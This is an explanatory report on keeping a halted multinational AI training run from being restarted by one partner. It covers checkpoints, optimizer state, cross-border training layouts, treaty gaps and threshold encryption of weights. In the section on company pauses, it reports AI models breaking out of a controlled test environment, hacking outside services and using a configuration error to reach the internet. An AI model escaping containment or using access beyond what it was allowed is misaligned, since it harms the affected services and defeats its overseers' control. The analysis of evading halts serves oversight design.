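# Preventing unilateral restart of a halted multinational AI training run

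## What it means to halt a shared training run, and who could restart it

If governments training an AI model together agree to stop, each has to consider whether the others will resume. A half-trained model is a set of files, and a country with those files and enough computing power can continue the training alone, openly or in secret. No such multinational project exists, so nobody has faced this problem in practice. But researchers have published designs for such a project and draft treaties with clauses on stopping. In 2026, the AI company OpenAI twice stopped part of its own training and later restarted it.

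A *training run* is the long computation that produces a model. The model consists of *weights*, numbers that start out more or less random and that training adjusts. The machines process a batch of text, measure how far off the model's predictions were, and calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced the error. They adjust all the weights slightly and repeat the process with the next batch, for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The size of each change also depends on earlier batches, because the training algorithm keeps running averages of past corrections to each weight and uses them to steady the next one. These averages make up the *optimizer state*.

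Hardware fails often in a computation of that size, so engineers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer state, from which training can continue. Continuing exactly where the run stopped also requires the position in the data, the random seeds, the code and the settings. Together with the checkpoint, these make up the *training state*. Most developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training follows, much of it *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behavior that earns high scores. A *halt* is a collective decision to stop a run, during pretraining or post-training, that stays in force until the partners agree to lift it.

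### A project with nine founders

The most concrete design for a shared project is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and models it on Intelsat, the organisation that a group of governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and the makers of advanced chips depend on the other four. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, and the project would hire one or more AI companies to develop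 the AI.

Half of the project's computing hardware would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill proposes this split because the United States would be unlikely to join on worse terms and has comparatively cheap electricity. But it would give one *host*, a country with some of the project's machines on its territory, a great deal of control. The United States would have half of the machines, 52% of the votes and, if the project hired one of the companies MacAskill gives as examples (Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind), quite possibly the engineers.

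MacAskill proposes two safeguards in case the United States defects, for example by taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders so that, if technically feasible, decrypting the model would require two-thirds of them (six of the nine). In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, he concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

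MacAskill describes the note as work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and he expects its specifics to be wrong. He has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. He now thinks it more likely that AI will accelerate its own development only fairly modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. These doubts are about whether to have a project, but any shared project with a dominant host would still have the problem that the safeguards address.

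The ability to pause is one of the main things MacAskill wants from the project. He thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable, and he would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over stopping and starting. Oddly, the Forethought treaty text has no rule for lifting a halt. It requires a two-thirds majority for a list of major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to enforce the organisation's agreements. Halting or resuming a run is not on the list, and everything else is decided by a simple majority of votes. Read literally, the text would let the United States restart a halted run with its own 52% of the votes, and the other founders could use only the divided weights and the kill switches to prevent it.

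The other founders could argue that resuming a run against their wishes might count as a question of enforcement. They could also point to the draft's provision for a responsible scaling policy, which would tie further development to safety conditions and could set the terms for resuming. Members would adopt that policy by two-thirds of the votes. For a major decision, MacAskill's summary of his proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty text requires only the votes. The other eight founders together hold 15% of the equity, and later members and countries in good standing can hold up to 33%. Without the separate count of founders, the United States could therefore reach two-thirds with the support of countries that hold no part of the model.

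### Three acts that "restart" can mean

Suppose nine countries set up a project along these lines and start training a model with one trillion weights. After 60% of the planned training, they agree to halt the run. Some months later, one country wants to resume it.

It could *resume the same run*. Its engineers would load the last checkpoint, restore the rest of the training state and do the remaining 40% of the computation. If all went well, they would produce the model that the nine countries had planned to build together.

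It could instead *train further from the halted model*. The engineers take the weights and train them on something else, such as a new body of text, a course of reinforcement learning or a set of military tasks. They need neither the original data nor the optimizer state, and they can stop whenever the model is good enough for their purpose, perhaps long before they have completed the missing 40%. The result is a different model from the planned one, and a government could argue in good or bad faith that it had left the halted run alone. A halt that forbade only resumption would encourage this kind of training. *Unilateral restart* therefore has to mean that one partner either continues the halted run or trains further from its result without the agreed consent.

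The remaining possibility is to *repeat the run from scratch*. This requires no files from the halted run, only knowledge of how the project did it and the full amount of computation, compared with 40% for resumption. Repetition is closer to starting a forbidden project than to restarting a halted one. Even destroying every checkpoint would not prevent this, so prevention depends on limits on chips and on large training runs.

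That ceiling depends on a party's share of the machines. For a rough estimate, assume that the whole run would take 100 days on all of the project's machines and that speed grows in proportion to the number of chips. The United States, with half of the machines, could finish the halted run in 80 days or repeat it in 200. Locking up the checkpoints could therefore add at most 120 days to its breakout time, the time a party that breaks the agreement needs to get to the forbidden result. If the other eight founders shared the remaining half equally, each would have a sixteenth of the machines and would need 640 days just to finish the run. The risk that one of them would finish it is hardly a threat unless it has other chips, but the risk that it would train the halted model further is, because a modest amount of additional training may be all it wants.

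The company developing the model could also restart the run, or at least help someone else do so. Its staff know the code and the settings, and a large AI developer would probably have its own data centres. Under pressure from its home government, the company could give a host that had seized the machines, by force or by law, what that host would otherwise have to reconstruct.

### Stopping a run and keeping it stopped

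A kill switch ends the computation. Its other effects depend on its design, which MacAskill leaves open. If it cuts the power or disables the machines, the partners lose the work done since the last checkpoint, but the chips remain, and so does that checkpoint on the storage system. The host owns the land under the building and controls the roads and power lines leading to it, so it can repair or bypass the switch, or move the storage to another site.

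Component failures often crash large training runs, so these runs depend on engineers being able to load the last checkpoint and continue. The same routine can reverse a halt caused by a simple kill switch. The switch is still useful because it lets a partner stop a run without the host's cooperation when hours may matter. But to keep the run stopped, the partners need lasting control over something a restart requires, whether that is the files, the keys to the files or the machines.

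MacAskill's design relies on encryption to prevent a restart. Dividing the model protects the halt as long as at least four of the nine founders refuse to cooperate. But that protection fails if anyone kept a readable copy from when the machines were working on the model.

### What draft treaties provide for resumption

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with an explicit resumption clause. It would forbid most large training runs instead of pooling them. Under Article IV, governments may not conduct or permit any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) or any post-training run of more than 10^23 FLOP. They must report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to an international agency, the ISIA, and may conduct smaller ones freely.

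The article provides for two kinds of stop. If the agency finds worrying capabilities or behaviour while monitoring a reported run, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue. If a government discovers a run on its territory that exceeds the limits, it must report and halt the run, which may resume only with the agency's approval. In both cases the agency, not the party that has the machines, decides whether the run can resume. The nine-country project would need a similar rule, which MacAskill's draft lacks.

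*Article IV* has no rule on who keeps the checkpoints of a run that a government has had to halt. Its only clause on checkpoints covers reported runs below the limit, and allows the agency to request copies, including one of the finished model. Inspectors can examine these copies, but the government keeps its own. Keeping an over-limit run halted therefore depends on the prohibition and on the agency's chances of noticing a breach.

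The article is also clearer about resumption than about further training. It bars "such a training run" from resuming, but a government could give the halted model a short course of new training and call this a new run, which needs no report if it uses less than 10^22 FLOP. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a trillion-weight model on about 1.7 billion tokens, even if every weight is used at every step. Adapting a model to a new purpose often takes less.

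MacAskill's draft has a similar gap. Members may train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the organisation's approval, but he does not specify whether the count includes computation done before a halt. If the count restarts after a halt, a member could finish any run planned at up to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and halted at 60% without crossing the threshold, because no more than 10^27 FLOP would remain. Both drafts could close the gap by counting all the computation that has ever gone into a set of weights.

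### Halts that a company could lift by itself

The only recent halts of large training runs are those that companies imposed on themselves. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Forlini, that policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at this point, and the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

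The word "pause" covered several different things. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, but did not give the dates. Right after the hack, OpenAI had also stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and had then let these workloads resume case by case. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout that hold.

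Ten days later, on 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, as it explained on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had described the large run as *planned* in August but as *previously paused* in September, so it is unclear whether its engineers resumed from a checkpoint or started the run for the first time.

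A second stop followed within weeks. One of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and the company paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported on 24 October that training had resumed. By then, OpenAI had moved training and testing into offline environments and set its strongest models to look for ways out of them, as it described on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

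Anthropic, by contrast, delayed a run that had not yet started. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the need for better security around the model's weights and better alignment, meaning closer agreement between the model's behaviour and human intentions (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the delay. In the essay, Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable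 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

In each of these cases one company chose to stop or wait, set the conditions for continuing, and remained the sole judge of whether it had met them. It also kept its weights, machines and staff. The pauses are therefore good evidence of how quickly a developer that still has everything it needs can resume training. They provide very little evidence about how to hold back a party that wants to restart, because nobody outside the company had to consent or held anything it needed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating such pacing across companies and countries.

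## What someone needs in order to carry on a halted run

OpenAI could restart its paused training because it had kept everything the run needed. A country that wants to carry on a halted run alone may have only part of the training state. It can cheaply replace most of what is missing, but not the weights, the chips or, if the halt came during reinforcement learning, the tasks the model was being trained on.

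In the earlier example, nine countries halt the training of a trillion-weight model after 60% of a 100-day run. If each training step processes 50 million tokens and takes 20 seconds on all of the project's machines together, the whole run has 432,000 steps and covers 21.6 trillion tokens.

### What a checkpoint contains

Chips do most of the arithmetic of training with 16-bit numbers. At 2 bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). Training also needs a full-precision copy of the weights, at 4 bytes each, because a single step often changes a weight by too little to register in 16 bits. Adam, the usual training algorithm, and its variant AdamW also keep two running averages for each weight, at 4 bytes each. These averages are called the optimizer state and take up 8 TB, which brings the total to 14 TB, or 14 bytes per weight. Some open models are larger. Kimi K3, which the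 Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need about 39 TB.

To update a weight w, Adam starts from the gradient g, which measures how strongly the model's error on the current batch responds to a small change in w. It first updates the two averages:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

Here m is the average of recent gradients and v the average of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂, typically 0.9 and 0.95 for large language models, determine how slowly old gradients fade. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which Adam corrects at step t:

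m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Then it changes the weight. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, gives a formula for AdamW that amounts to this:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The learning rate η sets the overall size of the step, λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction measures how consistent the gradients have been. If they keep pointing the same way, the fraction is close to 1 and the weight moves by about η. If they mostly cancel out, so that m̂ is a tenth of √v̂, the weight moves by a tenth of η.

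If someone wipes the averages and restarts the step count, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g² in the first step, so the fraction is 1 or −1 for practically every weight. Each weight then moves by the full η, which is ten times too far for the weight with the noisy gradients. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) traces sudden jumps in a model's error to this effect, in a method that adds new weights with no gradient history during training. The standard remedy is a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises gradually while the averages are rebuilt.

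The optimizer state fills up quickly. After k steps, an old value of v contributes only β₂ᵏ of its original share, which is 0.6% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 200. In the example, 200 steps take 67 minutes on all of the machines, so the 8 TB of optimizer state mostly reflects the last hour of training.

Newer methods shrink the optimizer state. Muon, an optimizer that some developers now prefer to AdamW for pretraining, keeps an average of past gradients for each weight but not of their squares. Engineers can also store the averages less precisely. *BitSnap* (2025) cut them from 32 bits to 8 and reports an effect of about 4.5% on how the loss (the model's prediction error) converged after a small model resumed training from the compressed checkpoint.

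| Contents of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2 TB |
| Both copies of the weights, AdamW averages in 8 bits | 8 | 8 TB |
| Both copies of the weights, Muon's single average | 10 | 10 TB |
| Both copies of the weights, AdamW averages in 32 bits | 14 | 14 TB |

A party that has only the 16-bit weights can convert them back to full precision. Rounding to the most common 16-bit format changes each weight by less than 0.4%, and further training can absorb errors of that size.

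### Whether destroying the optimizer state prevents a restart

Experiments show that a government could train a halted model further without its optimizer state. Partners who want to keep a working model for study therefore can't prevent further training by destroying only that state. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which describes a system for saving checkpoints, calls the optimizer state essential to a successful restart and says that it "cannot be omitted". That is correct for an engineer who wants to continue after a crash as if nothing had happened, but a government that wants a capable model doesn't need to resume the run so exactly.

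*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. The researchers took a model with 405 million weights that had trained on 300 billion tokens from one text collection and continued training it on 40 billion tokens from another, once with the optimizer's old averages and once without. The two runs differed slightly at first but ended with similar losses, and the researchers attributed the remaining difference to chance.

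Ibrahim and colleagues dropped the optimizer state in all their other experiments too, because developers who publish their weights rarely publish the optimizer state. They raised the learning rate again, lowered it gradually and mixed some of the old text into the new (5% when both collections were mainly English, 25% when the new one was German). The final loss and average benchmark score matched those of models trained from scratch on both collections together. This also held for models with 10 billion weights trained on the English collections. The length of the warm-up hardly affects the final loss, according to earlier experiments and to the fitted equation in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024).

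Kim trained a much smaller model, with 31 million weights, for 5,000 steps and then continued it for another 2,500 in several ways, repeating everything with seven random seeds. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended at 23.27 with wiped averages and at 23.92 with the old ones. The runs with wiped averages also started a new learning-rate schedule, while the others continued the old one, so the schedule may explain the whole difference. But if losing the averages did serious damage, it should have shown up here.

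A party restarting the run could change the optimizer, which would make most of the old optimizer state useless. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, trained models with 1.2 billion weights using AdamW, Muon or random mixtures of the two, then continued pretraining with every combination of original and new optimizer. At one fixed learning rate, models did better if they kept their original optimizer, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers tuned the learning rate for each combination.

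Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that naively switching from Adam to Muon made fine-tuning worse and disrupted what the model had learned, and that stronger updates did more damage. Zhao and colleagues also saw the model forget more of the original text when the optimizer changed, although benchmark scores did not suffer. Neither finding would stop a restart, because the restarting party can use the original type of optimizer with fresh averages. *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions* (2024) argues for keeping the average of squares when a model learns many tasks in turn, but also reports that the public code for such learning usually resets it.

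All these models are tiny compared with a trillion-weight model. The best evidence at that size comes from a commercial model, Composer 2, which the programming-tools company Cursor built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining with AdamW on data that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark and from 47.3 to 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench. A government with the weights of a halted model would be in much the same position as Cursor, except that its model would be unfinished.

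An unfinished run may be easier to continue than a finished one. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and raising it again disturbs the model. A run halted at 60% may not have reached that stage. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which deliberately went back to a checkpoint from before the learning rate was lowered when it trained its V2 model on another 6 trillion tokens.

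The delay is therefore short. Warm-ups usually last between 0.1% and 0.5% of the training steps. In the example, 172,800 steps remain, so the warm-up would take at most 864 steps, or just under five hours on all of the machines and ten on the half in the United States. Even if the warm-up contributed nothing to training, the United States would lose half a day from an 80-day job, plus perhaps some days of small trial runs to find a good learning rate. It would lose 120 days if the weights were destroyed as well.

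Someone might instead try to spoil the weights for training while leaving the model usable. Kim found a way to do this by accident, while working on how to repair imbalances between paired matrices in a language model. Multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing its partner by the same number leaves every answer unchanged, but the model then trains badly. After such an edit, a model with 124 million weights finished training at a perplexity of 24.6 instead of 20.8. Rescaling the pairs to equal size brought the result back to within 0.02 of the unedited model's, and anyone who knows about the edit can undo it this way in minutes.

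### Everything else in the training state

The position in the data and the random seeds matter only to someone who wants exactly the same run. For *ZOCheck* (2026), a system for recovering from failures during fine-tuning, the developers computed a fingerprint of all the weights after each step and counted a recovery as correct only if every bit matched an uninterrupted run. A party restarting a halted run doesn't need an exact match. If it loses its place in the data, the model will miss some text or read some twice, and Ibrahim and colleagues added old text on purpose.

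Large runs can tolerate having parts of the system repeatedly resume from an outdated state. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-weight model at Google while simulating constant hardware failures, so groups of chips kept rejoining the run with outdated weights and averages. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training without failures.

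The code and settings are harder to do without, but a competent team can write its own code. Cursor, for example, wrote its own low-level programs to train Kimi K2.5. To use the weights, the team must also know how the model's layers fit together, but the names and shapes of the matrices in the weights file reveal much of this. Short trial runs can find the missing settings, chiefly the learning rate and batch size.

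Staff knowledge shortens that work. Cursor, for example, learned that a fast approximation of division made reinforcement learning break down after roughly a hundred steps in one low-precision number format but did no harm in another. An outside team could lose weeks to such a fault, while engineers who had worked on the run would already know about it.

Training data matters most to a party that wants to finish the planned model. In the example, the full dataset is 21.6 trillion tokens, and a host may have stored only the part that its own machines were reading. The host could replace some of the rest, since much of it comes from the public internet, but training on substitute data would produce a somewhat different model. A party that only wants to adapt the model will choose its own data.

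Besides text, reinforcement learning needs an environment for the model to act in and a program or person to score the result. For Composer 2, Cursor gave each attempt its own small virtual computer with a codebase to work on, and ran hundreds of thousands of these computers at a time in each cluster. It also ran a copy of its product's server software so that the model could practise with the real tools, and it never trained twice on the same task. A country with only the weights would have to build all this or obtain it from a company that has it. For a run halted during reinforcement learning, controlling the environments could delay a restart by much more than destroying the optimizer state, at least if the restarting party wants the same skills.

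No file replaces the chips, which every kind of restart needs.

### Which country holds what when the run stops

How the partners divide the work among their sites determines who has the weights when the run is halted. The most common way to train across distant sites is *data parallelism*. Each site has a complete copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and regularly exchanges updates with the others so that the copies stay similar. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, at distances the developers have not published. One Google region with several data centres, in Iowa and Nebraska, spans about 100 kilometres, according to a conference presentation by Kryś and colleagues.

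If the nine founders worked this way, every host would have the entire model when the run stopped. A country with a sixteenth of the machines would have the same 2 TB of weights as the United States. Checkpoints add more copies, because training systems often keep them in the memory of other machines or on local disks. *Leto* (2026) notes that checkpoints stored this way survive the failure of a single machine.

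The design that Douillard and colleagues tested divides the machines into groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own optimizer. A central program merges their updates, covering each part of the model once every 24 steps, or every eight minutes in the example. To keep training through any failure, the program can continue with updates from a single group, and no group has to wait for the others. The same feature would make a unilateral restart possible, because if eight countries switched off their machines, the ninth could carry on with the copy of the model and the optimizer it already had.

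The alternative is to divide the model's layers among the sites, a method called *pipeline parallelism*. In a 96-layer model, the United States might compute 48 layers and the other eight founders six each. For every batch, each site passes its intermediate results on to the next, and corrections travel back the same way. No country has the whole model, and the run stops if any site stops. To restart it, the partners need the layers from every site. This is stricter than the two-thirds rule in MacAskill's proposal, but an accident at one site could also leave everyone without a complete model if there are no copies elsewhere.

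A host could try to approximate the layers it lacks. *All is Not Lost* (2025) proposes replacing a lost group of layers with a weighted average of the groups before and after it, then repairing the damage through further training. That might help a host that has nearly all the layers, but it offers little to one that has a continuous half of the model, since the missing half has a neighbour on only one side. A host could also collect layers over time. *LLMTailor* (2026) assembles a working checkpoint, including optimizer state, from the layers of several older checkpoints. If the partners moved layers between countries during the run, each host might end up with old versions of most of them.

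Dividing the layers also requires much faster connections. If the model passes on 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes for each token, and each step has 50 million tokens, 1 TB must cross each border in each direction every 20 seconds, which takes a steady 400 gigabits per second (Gbps). Data parallelism without measures to reduce traffic would take 800 Gbps, because each site would send an update for every weight in every step, or 2 TB. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise notes that dividing the model works better where bandwidth is scarce, and data parallelism where delays are long.

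Exchanging updates used to require more bandwidth than dividing a model between sites, but recent algorithms have reversed this. Kryś and colleagues report that sites can often cut traffic by a factor of up to 500 if they train separately for many steps between exchanges, and the Google design needed about one hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training. In the example, that leaves between 1.6 and 8 Gbps. *ResBM* (2026) proposes a way to compress the intermediate results of a divided model, but says they are harder to compress than updates. It adds that larger models ease the problem somewhat, because doubling the width of the layers multiplies the computation by eight but the traffic by only four.

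Finer divisions do not work over such distances. Splitting each layer among sites would require an exchange at every layer, which *CrossPipe* (2025) describes as unsuitable for separate data centres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so they take 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 kilometres between, say, Texas and Japan. With 96 layers and one exchange per layer in each direction, the machines would wait almost ten seconds per batch.

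Most long-distance training runs so far have kept a full copy of the model at each site. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a Google experiment that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Prime Intellect had earlier trained the 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1 over the internet on several continents, synchronising the copies every 38 minutes. Microsoft instead divides the model itself among the sites of its "AI superfactory", but *PowerScale* (2026) describes this approach as inefficient and fragile over ordinary long-distance networks. In *GeoTrain* (2026) simulations of three sites, the planning software moved all the work to one site when connections were slow, which in a multinational project would give a single host everything needed to carry on the run.

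Both layouts seem feasible for governments that can pay for the cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, an Epoch AI researcher concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at the largest scale, but doubts that the developers who train this way will gather enough chips this decade. A group of governments that already owns the chips would not have that problem. Full copies are cheaper to connect, so the reason to choose divided layers would be security.

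Reinforcement learning can undo the benefit of dividing the weights among sites. In this phase, many machines only run the model to produce attempts, and they need little contact with the machines that adjust the weights. During the Composer 2 run, a partner company, Fireworks AI, ran the model for Cursor in clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights, and each cluster rebuilt the full model from them. If the nine countries organised this phase the same way, every site that produced attempts would have a complete and nearly current copy of the model when the halt came, even if no site had one during pretraining.

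## Threshold encryption: saved checkpoints that no country can open alone

When a shared run stops, several countries will probably have the complete checkpoint on their own machines. That would matter less under *threshold encryption*, which can prevent any one country from reading a stored file alone. The decryption key exists only in parts (*key shares*), and a set number of the holders must act together to use it. MacAskill's note for Forethought proposes such protection for the weights "if technically feasible". It is feasible for a checkpoint in storage, and most of the mathematics is about thirty years old or older. It is much less clear that locking the checkpoints prevents a restart.

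### Why simpler arrangements fall short

The note proposes encrypting the weights and distributing "parts" to the founders, which could mean parts of the model or parts of a key. If the partners cut the 2 TB of 16-bit weights into nine files, each founder would get 222 GB of readable weights. Recovering the exact model would take all nine files, so any one founder could block the others, and a host that had collected eight could try to replace the missing weights through further training. Under threshold encryption with a threshold of six, any six founders could together decrypt the whole model, but five could not read any of it.

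Ordinary encryption uses a single key, which someone has to keep. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), a request for proposals from the US standards body, describes a party with access to the whole key as a point of failure for both secrecy and availability. In a shared project, the keeper could restart the run alone, or lose the key and lock everyone out. If all nine founders had a copy, losing one would hardly matter, but any of them could restart the run alone.

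The partners could also keep the whole key on a server that releases it once six governments have approved, but then only software enforces the rule. Whoever controls the server can change the software or read the key from its memory, and if the server is in a data centre on the host's territory, the host controls it. With threshold encryption, no machine holds a complete key for the host to seize.

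### Dividing a secret number

The basic method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, and MacAskill suggests it in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter edition. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine founders with a threshold of six would need 126 locks, and each founder would carry 56 keys.

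Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The secret is the curve's height at x = 0, and each holder gets its height at a different nonzero x. Any k holders can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the secret.

Take a secret of 7, five holders and a threshold of three. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and uses them as the other coefficients:

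f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

"Mod 17" means taking the remainder after division by 17. At x = 2 the sum is 33, so the share is 16. The shares at x = 1 to 5 are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

To recover the secret, each holder's share gets a multiplier that depends only on which holders take part. For the holder at position i, it is the product of j / (j − i) over the other participants' positions j. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

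3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7

Holders 3, 4 and 5 have the multipliers 10, −15 and 6. They get 100 − 210 + 66 = −44, which is also 7 modulo 17.

Now suppose that holders 1 and 2 try to recover the secret without a third holder. They know that the secret equals 3·15 − 3·16 plus the third share, or the third share minus 3. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. The curve 5x + 10x² fits their two shares if the secret is 0, the curve 1 + 12x + 2x² fits if it is 1, and exactly one curve fits for each of the other fifteen candidates. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 17 candidates are equally likely. More computing power would not help the two holders, since their shares contain no information about the secret. Real systems use a prime with dozens of digits instead of 17.

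### Locking a 14-terabyte checkpoint

The founders could apply this method to the checkpoint itself, number by number. Each share would be as large as the original, so nine founders would store 126 TB between them. That is affordable, but they would have to process all of it again whenever they renewed the shares. It is more practical to encrypt the checkpoint with a fast cipher and protect only the cipher's short key:

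1. Before the run, the founders jointly create a key pair. Anyone can encrypt with the *public key*. Only the *private key* can decrypt, and it exists solely as nine key shares.
2. When the training system saves a checkpoint, it draws a random *file key* of 32 bytes and uses it to encrypt the 14 TB with a standard cipher such as AES.
3. The system encrypts the file key with the public key, stores the result next to the checkpoint and wipes the file key from memory.
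4. To open the checkpoint, six founders apply their shares to the encrypted file key. Their combined results yield the file key, which decrypts the 14 TB.

The encryption costs little time. If 1,000 machines each encrypt 2 GB per second, they need seven seconds per checkpoint.

A stricter design would also divide the fast cipher's work among the founders, so that even the file key never existed in one place. Brandão and Peralta call such ciphers "threshold-unfriendly". AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a 14 TB checkpoint has 875 billion blocks. The NIST call recommends a speed test on at least one block for proposals to divide AES among several parties, and gives 256 operations as an example of a larger test.

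### Decrypting without assembling the key

Six founders could send their shares to one machine, which would calculate the private key, use it and delete it. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing device that worked this way. Desmedt and Frankel point out in *Threshold cryptosystems* (1990) that whoever receives all the shares may keep the key. If the founders agreed just once to resume the run and the host's machine assembled the private key, the host could keep it and open every later checkpoint alone.

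In their solution, each holder does part of the decryption with its own share and passes on only the result. They built it on the ElGamal system, in which everyone knows a number g, the private key is a secret exponent a, and the public key is gᵃ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random r and sends two numbers, gʳ and m·(gᵃ)ʳ. The second number is the message multiplied by a mask, (gᵃ)ʳ. Someone who knows a can compute the same mask by raising gʳ to the power a, then divide it out to recover m.

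If the founders have divided a by Shamir's method, they can build the mask from separate contributions. Raising gʳ to a sum of exponents is the same as raising it to each exponent and multiplying the results, so each holder raises gʳ to the power of its own share and publishes the result. Recovering the share from that result means solving the *discrete logarithm* problem, which no known method can do on ordinary computers when the numbers are large enough.

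The earlier example works here with g = 8 and remainders modulo 103, because the powers of 8 then repeat every 17 steps. The private key is 7 and the public key is 8⁷, or 72. To encrypt the message 5 with r = 2, the sender transmits 8² = 64 and 5·72², which leaves 67. Holders 1, 2 and 3 raise 64 to the powers 15, 16 and 10 and publish 30, 66 and 100. Anyone can now combine these with the multipliers 3, −3 and 1:

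30³ · 66⁻³ · 100 = 34 (mod 103)

Dividing 67 by 34 modulo 103 gives 5, the message. At no point did anyone calculate the private key.

A founder might pretend to cooperate and publish a wrong number. In the scheme from Das, Ren and Yang's *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH* (2026), each encrypted message and each partial result comes with a proof that the others can check, so they can discard a false contribution. Das and colleagues also prove the scheme secure against an attacker who chooses its victims during the attack. The standard proofs for ElGamal assume that the attacker fixes its targets in advance, but an intelligence service has no reason to do so.

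When six founders open a checkpoint, its file key appears in full on the machine that decrypts it. But that key decrypts only that checkpoint, and the private key that protects all the others remains divided.

### Creating, checking and renewing the shares

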